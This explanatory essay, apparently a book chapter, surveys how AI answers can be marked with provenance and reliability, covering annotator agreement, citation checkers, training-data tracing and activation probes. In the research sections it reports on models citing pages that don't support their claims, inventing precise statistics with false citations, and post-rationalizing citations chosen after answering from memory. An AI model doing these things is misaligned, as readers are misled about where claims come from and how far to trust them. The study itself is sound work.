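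Giving a conclusion the weakest mark among its supporting claims can still overstate its reliability. If a conclusion needs three independent claims and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 73 percent. The weakest mark can also understate reliability, as the rule for total income sometimes does. The order of the marks doesn't track accuracy either, since a model that recalls the capital of France is more likely to be right than one that forecasts a county's income.

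These marks also don't show sampling error. Suppose the survey page gives margins of error of $3,000 for 2019 and $4,000 for 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the first becomes $3,750, so the margin for the difference is √(3,750² + 4,000²), or about $5,500. The rise after inflation was only $4,500, so real incomes may not have risen, and there may be no rise for the factory to explain. The 6 percent figure therefore needs a mark of reliability, such as its margin, in addition to "calculated".

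### How much background knowledge to allow

Rashkin and colleagues consider a statement supported by a source, or "attributable" to it, if an ordinary reader would accept the statement with "According to" and the source's name in front. The difficulty is deciding how much the reader may add to the content of the source.

They illustrate this with a source that gives the running times of three films: 178 minutes for *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. A system concludes that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the source doesn't mention that these films make up the trilogy, and it specifies the theatrical edition only for the first. Most readers would fill in both missing facts without noticing.

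The inflation adjustment for Alder County has a similar gap. It assumes that county prices rose as fast as national prices, which neither page confirms. A strict annotator would call the 6 percent rise unsupported, while a lenient one would accept it. A marking scheme can reduce such disagreements by listing what annotators may assume, such as arithmetic and common definitions, but not local facts. It can also show the assumption in the mark, as in "calculated with national prices".

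### How far annotators agree

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, because two people who guess will sometimes give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when annotators agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether a court had applied an article of law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6 percent of 1,015 cases. One answered yes half the time and the other 67 percent of the time, so they would have agreed on about half the cases by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.666 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.33.

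Agreement is also low for claims about causes and feelings. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators whether an AI system's one-sentence summaries of customer service calls were factual. In one case, the system attributed a customer's choice of insurance plan to the plan's comprehensive coverage. The customer had said they were happy with the coverage, but they were also moving, and some annotators thought the move was the more likely reason. Kappa was 0.28 at first and 0.58 after annotators received step-by-step guidelines. It reached 0.82 only after Shin and colleagues removed the ambiguous claims, 53 about relations such as causes and 31 about feelings.

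People agree much more often when they only have to compare a factual claim with a passage. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) had two additional annotators recheck 50 claims, using the passage behind the original label. All three sets of labels matched for 94 percent of the claims. But these two annotators didn't have to find the passage, a step where annotators can easily differ. To allow for such differences, the original procedure keeps the label based on evidence when one annotator finds evidence for or against a claim and another finds too little to decide.

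| What annotators judged | Agreement | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a given passage supports or refutes a claim (*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*) | 94% (three sets of labels) | – |
| Whether a source supports a whole output (Rashkin and colleagues) | 88–92% (pairs) | 0.69–0.79 |
| Which source sentences a sentence came from (Zhu and colleagues) | – | 0.60–0.74 |
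| Quotation, compression, inference or others (Zhu and colleagues) | – | 0.49–0.62 |
| Whether an interpretation of a call is factual, with guidelines (Shin and colleagues) | – | 0.58 |
| Whether a court implicitly applied an article (*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*) | 66.6% (one pair) | 0.33 |

The scores come from different tasks and slightly different formulas, so small gaps between rows mean little. Zhu and colleagues' annotators also started from labels that GPT-4o had suggested, which may have made them agree more with each other. It is still plausible, as the scores suggest, that people agree fairly well on whether a source supports a claim and less well on what kind of reasoning connects the two.

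Annotators can also agree with each other and still be too lenient. Rashkin and colleagues had two experts recheck 50 conversational answers, and agreement between annotators and experts was only 0.54, compared with 0.76 among the annotators. Many of the disagreements were about names. One answer described a charity set up by the singer John Mayer, but the passage gave only the founder's surname. The experts rejected the match that the annotators had accepted.

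Annotators will still disagree about some claims even with better instructions. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) attributes disagreements to ambiguous text, unclear guidelines and differences between annotators, and argues for recording the competing interpretations instead of treating them as noise. A "disputed" mark might be more accurate than the majority label for the claim that the factory was the main reason incomes rose.

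Marking claims by hand is also expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, verifying each claim from scratch cost about $7.50. At that price, checking the seven claims about Alder County would cost more than $50, so software would have to assign the marks in everyday answers.

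## Marking claims by checking them against sources

When an AI system has documents to work from, the model can add a mark after each sentence as it writes the answer, or a separate program can add the marks later by comparing the finished answer with the documents.

### Training a model to mark its own sentences

GenProve, the model that Wei and colleagues trained, ends each factual sentence with a tag containing one or more triples. Each triple consists of a document, a sentence in that document and a relation (quotation, compression or inference). For the Alder County sentence about inflation, the tag could have three triples, one for a quotation of the 2019 median and two for inferences from the 2025 median and the price page.

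A model needs examples of correctly tagged answers to learn this. Wei and colleagues built a dataset of such examples, ReFInE, from an existing collection of questions with source documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed triples for each answer sentence, and three annotators removed or corrected the unusable ones. Three experts then checked that the cited sentences fully supported the answer sentence and that each relation was correct. The dataset has 12,540 examples for the first stage of training, 5,256 for the second and 4,838 for testing.

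In the first stage, a small open model called Qwen3-8B learned to imitate the tagged answers. In the second, the model wrote several answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combined two rewards:

- Content: for each sentence the model wrote, the program found the most similar sentence in the reference answer and measured how much of the wording overlapped.
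- Provenance: for each sentence in the reference answer, the program found the most similar sentence the model had written and compared the two sets of triples.

In both cases, a sentence without a close enough match earned nothing.

The comparison of triples uses a measure called F1. Precision, P, is the share of the model's triples that also appear in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference triples that the model reproduced. F1 combines them:

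F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference has the three triples above for the sentence about inflation, and the model gives only two. It gives the right relation for the 2019 median but labels the price figure "quotation" instead of "inference". One of its two triples is right, so P is 1/2. It reproduced one of the three reference triples, so R is 1/3, and F1 is 0.40. The wrong label lowers the score as much as citing the wrong document would.

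The table shows the average F1 on the test questions, as a percentage, for GenProve and some of the 14 general models in the comparison. It also shows ratings from 0 to 5 by three human experts, who judged the tags and the text separately on 200 of the questions.

| Model | F1, exact triples | Human rating of tags | Human rating of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 3.83 | 4.29 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 2.90 | 4.15 |
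| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 3.23 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 32.5 | 2.63 | 4.03 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 3.17 | 4.24 |

GPT-5's F1 is less than half of Gemini's, but the experts rated the two models' tags almost equally and put GPT-5 ahead of GLM-4.5. Exact matching probably underrates GPT-5. If two source sentences contain the same fact, a model that cites the one missing from the reference gets no credit. A model also gets no credit for writing "compression" where the reference has "quotation", although Zhu and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about such labels. Even a correct sentence gets no credit if the reference answer makes a different point. GPT-5's wording overlapped much less with the reference answers than Gemini's did, though the experts thought the two models' text was about equally good.

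GenProve, by contrast, was trained on examples annotated through the same process as the test set, so it may have picked up the annotators' habits. Its lead in the human ratings is therefore better evidence that the training worked than its lead in F1. The general models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

GenProve's F1 rises to 92.4 when only the document has to be right, so most of its errors concern the sentence or the label. The documents in ReFInE are short passages, so a reader with the right one can find the evidence quickly. Citing the wrong sentence would be a bigger problem on a long web page.

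F1 was 50.5 after the first training stage and hardly changed in the second, but a model acting as judge rated the answers and tags higher overall after the second stage. When Wei and colleagues used only the provenance reward in that stage, F1 rose to 60.3, but the text moved much further from the reference answers. Training only for accurate provenance tags may therefore improve the tags at the expense of the answer.

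The experts rated GenProve's tags lowest for inference, at 1.94, compared with 4.16 for quotation and 2.57 for compression. No other model scored above 1.3 for inference. These low scores are partly due to the rating rules, which gave a model zero for a relation that the reference used and the model didn't. Some of the models may therefore have found the right evidence but labelled the inference a quotation. That is still a serious mistake, because a reader can confirm a quotation at a glance but has to think about whether an inference follows, and the wrong label removes the prompt to do so.

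### Checking a finished answer

A separate checker works with text from any model. It splits the answer into claims, retrieves passages that may be relevant to each one, and tests whether the passages entail the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passages must also accept the claim. It usually labels each claim "supported" or "not supported", and some checkers add a label for claims that the passages contradict.

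Researchers often compare claim checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether documents support claims. The test set has 29,320 claims. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing would score about 50 percent.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best systems scored about 79.5 in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson work for Genstrata, the company behind GauntletScore, one of the two systems tied for first. They froze their system before the test and ran it once, which makes the result more credible than most vendors' figures.

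The average covers a wide range of scores. GauntletScore got 91 percent on the easiest dataset but only 60 percent on ExpertQA, which uses specialists' questions. The test also supplies the right document with each claim. A checker that has to find its own passages may be less accurate in use, because it can fail to find the right ones.

GauntletScore asks models from three providers questions about each claim and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Used alone, two of these models accepted about 89 percent of supported claims and caught about 67 percent of unsupported ones. The third model was stricter. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the combined system accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than the third model alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Their balanced accuracy was statistically indistinguishable, so combining models mainly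 changed which errors the checker made.

A verdict without an explanation doesn't help much when a reader disagrees with it. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small checker that also explains its decision. They started with explanations written by a larger model and discarded those that came with a wrong verdict or didn't make the right verdict easier to predict. Later in training, they rewarded the checker if its explanation led a weaker, untrained model to the right verdict.

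On average across 12 tests, FaithLens outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3, two much larger OpenAI models. Its training reward favours explanations that lead to the right answer, which is what a reader needs. But an explanation could receive the reward just by making the verdict obvious, so the reason it gives may not be the one that determined the verdict.

### How many citations hold up

Checkers of this kind have produced most of the recent estimates of how well AI research tools cite their sources. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39 percent (GPT-5 Mini) to 77 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. A reader who skims the linked page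 will usually see something relevant and may not check whether it supports the claim.

Support also fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79 to 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 percent. The researchers attribute these drops to information overload.

The way they scored citations may explain some of the decline. They judged each link separately, so a claim that needs two pages to support it, such as the 6 percent rise in Alder County, could fail against both. A report based on many pages probably has more such claims. They also applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which the model may not have intended. The true rates of support are therefore probably somewhat higher, but this wouldn't explain why GPT-5.4 declined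 so much more than Claude.

Other tests give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On another, with 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search tool Perplexity, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. Amani and colleagues' figure for citations in chatbot answers was lower still, at 30 to 46 percent. The tests differ in their questions, how they match claims to citations and how strict the judge is, so no single figure describes AI search in general.

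Models also add unsupported material even when summarising a single document. Hobbs and Hinson cite October 2026 figures from Vectara, a company that tests for this, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent, so newer models aren't reliably better at this.

The largest study with human judges counts problems per answer. The European Broadcasting Union's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) describes its work with the BBC, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because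 of poor sourcing.

The journalists did this work in June and July 2025, according to the BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the study. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* notes that they tested free versions of the assistants. The products have changed since then, but the EBU was still using these figures to argue for regulation in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The 31 percent also can't be compared with per-claim rates, because one bad citation can count against an answer that has ten good ones.

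### What "unsupported" can mean

A claim can fail a check for reasons that should worry a reader to very different degrees. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research systems in which several AI agents share the work. Some search and take notes, and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and sorted the errors into four types. The claim that incomes in Alder County rose 6 percent after inflation could go wrong in each of these ways:

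- Hallucination: nothing the agent received supports a rise of 6 percent.
- Uncited input: the figure comes from another agent's note, which had no citation.
- Uncited output: the agent had good sources but left out the citations.
- Insufficient citations: the agent cites the survey page but not the price page.

The last two are failures of bookkeeping, and the claim itself may be perfectly well supported. The three systems had very different mixtures of these errors:

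| System | Claims that their citations support | Share of errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original pages. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. An "unsupported" flag would look the same in both reports, but the first error should be fixed by adding the missing citation and the second by deleting the claim.

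Knowing the type of error also helps in choosing a repair. Most of AI-Q's errors began with the orchestrator, so Hirsch and colleagues told it not to use information without citations. In a separate trial, they gave it extracts from the original pages instead of the other agents' notes. Each change raised the share of supported claims from about 65 to 70 percent on 50 questions. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

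### Why many flags are false alarms

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, and its sources fail to support 10 of them. A checker catches 80 percent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of the supported ones. It therefore flags 8 unsupported claims and 9 supported ones, and misses 2 unsupported claims. A reader who follows up all 17 flags will find that just over half of them are wrong.

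In general, if p is the share of claims that are unsupported, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

The next table repeats the calculation with the rates for the two models that Hobbs and Hinson tested alone. These models caught about 67 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11 percent of supported ones. The last column assumes that 40 of the 100 claims are unsupported, which is roughly AI-Q's rate.

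| Out of 100 claims | 10 unsupported, c = 80%, f = 10% | 10 unsupported, c = 67%, f = 11% | 40 unsupported, c = 67%, f = 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 8 | 6.7 | 26.8 |
| Supported claims flagged | 9 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 40% | 80% |
| Unsupported claims missed | 2 | 3.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of unflagged claims that are unsupported | 2% | 4% | 20% |

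The same checker's flags are right 40 percent of the time on the better report and 80 percent of the time on the worse one. Unflagged claims are more reliable on the better report, while one in five on the worse report is unsupported. As AI systems improve, a larger share of flags will be false alarms unless the checkers improve too, and the remaining errors may also be harder to catch.

The arithmetic affects published error rates as well. The first checker in the table would report that 17 percent of claims are unsupported when the true figure is 10. If we know its error rates, we can work back from the measured share, m:

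p = (m − f) / (c − f) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

This correction needs human labels for many claims. Hirsch and colleagues had labels for 50 sentences, and their method matched 76 percent of them. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand. Those samples are too small to correct the rates precisely, so the studies' percentages could be off by several points or more.

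An alternative to flagging doubtful claims is to mark the ones that have passed a strict test. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tried this on numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A language model accepted 19 of 53 claims that didn't trace back to the cited source. When a stricter program also had to accept each claim, 51 of the 52 accepted claims were traceable. But the stricter program certified only about a third of the traceable claims, and in a follow-up sample, most of the claims it left out were fine.

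GauntletScore is similarly reliable on a subset of claims. Its two faster models both found 20 percent of the test claims supported with high confidence, and they were right about 98.7 percent of those. Marking such claims "verified" would let readers skip checking them, but only if readers understood that a claim without the mark is merely unchecked.

In some uses, even a few missed errors are unacceptable. Hobbs and Hinson report that in September 2026 a US appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, proposed requiring a person to verify the cited authorities and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Under that rule, a checker could help the reviewer find the relevant passage but couldn't be used to decide which citations to skip.

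### What products show

Most AI search tools put a numbered link or a source's name beside a sentence. This shows readers where to look, but not whether anyone has checked the sentence against the source, or whether it is a quotation or an inference. Some tools point to a more exact place. Onweller and colleagues mention an Anthropic feature for developers that links a statement to the exact characters in a document. Readers then don't have to search the page, but they still have to judge whether the passage supports the statement.

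Google tried a more explicit scheme in 2023 with Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. When a user pressed a button, the system searched the web for material on the statements in the answer. It highlighted a statement in green if it found similar content, and in orange if it found content that differed or found nothing relevant. Orange therefore combined contradicted claims with claims the search found nothing about, which researchers usually keep separate. Text had no highlight if the system couldn't assess it or if it wasn't a factual statement.

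GauntletScore's more detailed reports, meant for professional reviewers, give each claim one of several levels, such as "Confirmed", "Probably true" or "Leans true", with a short reason and the passages that support or contradict it. The system lists opinions and forecasts separately and doesn't score them, whereas a simple supported-or-not test would mark the Alder County forecast for 2028 as unsupported.

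### A page can support a claim without being its source

A checker can establish that a page supports a claim, but not that the model took the claim from that page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. They call it faithful if the model also had the document when it wrote the statement and the document causally affected what it wrote.

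Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. It retrieves a page with the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", answers "Berlin" and cites the page. The citation is correct, but the model may have drawn the answer from its training and then searched for a page that agreed. They call this post-rationalization, and it can't be detected from the answer alone.

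To detect it, they tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a document the model hadn't cited for that statement, and asked the question again. A model that chose its citations by reading for meaning should have ignored the added phrase. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

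In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the four words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

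The control measures how often the model cites the document without the added phrase. If the model already cited a document for another sentence, it will cite that document somewhere in its answer again. A high rate for such documents can therefore result from how the researchers chose them, which may explain part of Wallat and colleagues' 55 percent. For relevant but uncited documents, the control rate is zero. Adding the phrase led the model to cite these documents in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 3 percent on a set based on web pages.

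These rates are much lower than 57 percent, but the two studies used different models, phrases and ways of counting, and neither tested a current commercial system. The method can overcount unfaithful citations, because four words may contain much of a short claim, so the altered document sometimes does offer a little support. It can also miss some, because a citation that stays where it was may still be unfaithful, as in the Berlin example.

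Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to reduce post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two post-rationalized about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. GenProve's training rewards citations that match experts' judgments about which sentences support the answer, but a model could score perfectly on that measure and still have written the answer from memory.

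A more direct test is to change or remove a source and see how the answer changes. Pang and colleagues express this as the sensitivity of the output's probability to one part of the external context, such as a retrieved page. If a model gives the figure $79,500 for Alder County a probability of 0.9 with the survey page and almost zero without it, the page clearly mattered. If the probability of "Berlin" is 0.99 with or without the page about Germany, that page had no effect on the answer. The test can miss a page's influence when another page contains the same fact, because removing either one changes little even if the model relied on both.

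A correct citation is enough for most everyday questions. Somebody who wants to know the median income in Alder County can open the survey page and read the number, whether or not the model also learned it in training. But a mark such as "reported" describes where a claim came from, and a check after the fact can't establish that. When a system writes first and adds citations later, the accurate mark is "a source agrees" rather than "taken from this source".

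The difference matters when the model's prior belief may have determined which pages it cites. A system that looks for a page to support what it has already written can miss others that contradict it. Every citation in the answer would then be correct, and a checker that reads only the cited pages would find nothing wrong. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader can't easily tell whether a passage settles the question. Suppose a doctor asks what dose of a drug to give a patient with kidney disease. A model that learned the standard dose in training may cite a guideline's general dose and overlook the lower dose for kidney disease a few pages later. The doctor finds the model's dose on the cited page and has no sign that the model never used the guideline to answer the question.

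## Marking claims that come from the model's training

The system that answered the question about Alder County has no record of where the model learned about the battery factory. An agency that lost its record of a donor could run the hot deck again on the same file and find the same person, but nobody can recover the source of the factory claim this way.

### Why training leaves no record

During training, a program takes a batch of texts and measures how badly the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). It then adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, to make the errors slightly smaller. In the simplest version, the weights change from θ to

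θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

B is the number of texts in the batch and η is a small step size. Each g is the gradient for one text, a list of numbers showing how the error on that text would change if each weight increased a little.

Training repeats this step many times and keeps only the final weights. Each final weight is its starting value plus the sum of many small changes, and the individual changes can't be recovered from the final value. Each gradient also depends on the weights at that moment, so the effect of an article about the factory depends on everything the model trained on before it.

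There are also far too few weights for each document to have its own. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, contains 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 144 for every weight.

### Searching the training text

If a developer has kept the training data, a program can search it for the words of an answer. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. Looking up a phrase means repeatedly halving the list, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. For each answer, the system then works as follows:

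1. Starting from each word of the answer, it finds the longest passage that appears verbatim in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer, and highlights the matching passages for the user.

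The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, and the top document averaged 1.82. Liu and colleagues also used these ratings to tune the system, so that average may be slightly too high.

OLMoTrace finds training documents that share exact wording with a model's answer, but those documents may not have caused the answer. The phrase "a battery factory opened in 2021" could match an article about another county, even if the model learned about Alder County from an article that used different words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

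An exact search can also miss text whose wording has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match. Hohensinner and colleagues also point out that major developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't run such a search on the most widely used models.

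### Estimating which texts mattered

Influence functions estimate the causal effect of a particular training text on an answer, meaning how the answer would change if the model had been trained without that text. They do this without retraining the model.

A simple example of the idea is a "model" that consists of one number, the average income of 1,000 households. Suppose the average is $60,000 and one household earns $160,000. Without that household, the average would be $59,899.90, a fall of $100.10. An influence function estimates the fall as $100 by dividing the household's distance from the average, $100,000, by the number of households.

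For a language model, the influence of a training text z on an answer q is

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) and g(q) are the gradients for the text and the answer. H, the Hessian, is a table of numbers describing how the gradients change as the weights change. Roughly, a text gets a high score if training on it makes the answer more likely. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

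Even with an approximate H, the method needs a gradient for every training text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) explain that ranking all the training data for one question takes about as much computation as the original training. They therefore used a sample of 5 million documents and only 80 questions for each of two models.

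*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) avoided repeating this work by compressing and storing each text's gradient. Its method, TrackStar, covered all 160 billion tokens of training data for an 8-billion-parameter model. The index took up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage of a few hundred words. At the same rate, an index for OLMo 2 would need about 2,500 terabytes.

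Model size is now less of an obstacle than the amount of training data. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. But each run covered only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, and OLMo 2's training data is about 18 million times larger. *Influcoder* (2026) describes ordinary influence methods as too computationally demanding for modern training sets, and proposes training a small model to imitate their rankings.

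### Influential texts often don't state the fact

The most influential text for a fact is often not one that states it. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with an ordinary keyword search on about 5,400 facts. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
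|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding evidence, and TrackStar was much better at finding texts that affected the model. One example suggests why. Completing a sentence about where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly wrote "Addis Ababa", but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had apparently guessed the city from the name. A claim that looks recalled can therefore be a correct inference from as little as a first name.

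In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the link between facts and documents by deleting text from the training data and retraining the models. For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, as well as sentences with only one of the two names, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on facts that the training data had covered fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 percent in one set of models and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent in another.

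So most of the facts the models got right didn't depend on the sentences that seemed to teach them. Some of this is an artefact of the test. The filter missed some alternative names, and the questions were multiple choice, so deleting "Warsaw" also removed a tempting wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Sindlinger and colleagues then looked only at facts the models lost after the deletion. Even for these, at most 35 percent of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both names. Many mentioned just one, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

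These were small models, and the results may not carry over to large ones. Chang and colleagues found that influential texts were more likely to state the fact as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters. Ruis and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite trend. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of factual questions with a 7-billion-parameter model and 30 percent with a 35-billion-parameter one. The evidence is weak because they used 40 factual questions per model, and fewer than half were the same for both.

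Ruis and colleagues almost never found the answers to simple mathematics problems in the most influential training documents. Those documents often demonstrated the method instead, in formulas or code. If a model does a sum without running a program, there may be no source to cite for the result.

Checking influence estimates also takes a lot of computation, because it requires retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time for this.

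### Training a model to name its sources

A developer who can change the training process can attach a label to each document, so that the model learns the label along with the content. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. The researchers inserted each document's identifier after every sentence in it, then trained the model to answer questions and give the identifier. They used half the documents for this second stage and tested the model on the other half.

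When the model answered correctly, the first document it named was the right one 47.3 percent of the time. The identifiers contained parts of the surnames in each document, so the model might have guessed them, but it was still right 39.8 percent of the time when the identifiers were random numbers. Inserting an identifier after every sentence made the training text about 80 percent longer. Inserting it once, at the end of the document, worked only if the model recited the rest of the document before naming it.

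Real documents are harder, because they are longer and an answer rarely repeats their wording. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used document titles as identifiers and compared several kinds of training. In their own method, language models wrote extra practice questions from the documents. Some questions gave a title and asked about the content, and others required an answer that cited the right titles. The practice material was seven times as long as the documents.

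The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct. The first three rows are for a 7-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues simply gave GPT-4.1 three examples and asked it for citations.

| Method | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | New fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on titles | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
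| Extra practice questions | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for citations | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The columns don't all measure origin. For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counted as correct if the document supported the claim. For the other two, the citation had to name the document the question came from. The fictional documents test origin best, because the model couldn't have learned their contents anywhere else. For these documents, about a quarter of the citations were correct, far more than without the practice questions but too few for a reader to rely on.

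*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets much higher accuracy by using much broader labels. It gives one label to each of five datasets used to fine-tune a model, such as a collection of medical questions. The model trains on two versions of each example, an ordinary one and one with a special marker at the start and the dataset's label at the end. When a developer later adds the marker to a question, the model includes a label in its answer.

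The labels were right about 96 percent of the time for both models tested. But a separate small model classified the finished answers correctly about 98 percent of the time, so an answer's subject or style was usually enough to identify its dataset. DebugLM remained accurate when the answer was a single letter, which gave other methods little information. But it could still use the question, and a question about symptoms points to the medical dataset whatever the answer is.

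A dataset label can help a developer find and remove the cause of unwanted behavior in a model. It would be less useful to a reader in Alder County, who can't use "learned from web pages" to check whether a factory opened. Mo and colleagues tried finer labels, including one for each of 199 invented authors, but they leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. The method also requires access to training, so nobody can add it to a finished model.

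In all these methods, the model generates the label the same way as the rest of its answer. The label is therefore a recalled claim about a source, and it can be wrong even when the answer is right.

### Reading the model's internal activations

A simpler aim is to find out whether a claim came from the supplied text or from training, without identifying a document. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about what the model is doing. In the simplest kind, the probability that a claim came from training is

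p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns from examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

The examples need known origins, so Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, made them from Wikipedia passages. They first tested whether a model could produce a name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it from training; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. They then recorded the model's activations as it completed a sentence with the name.

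On three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best probes reached an average F1 of 0.95 to 0.96 across the two kinds of claim. Classifiers that used only the words of the passages reached about 0.65 to 0.68. Without further training, the probes were 92 to 99 percent accurate on two other sets of questions.

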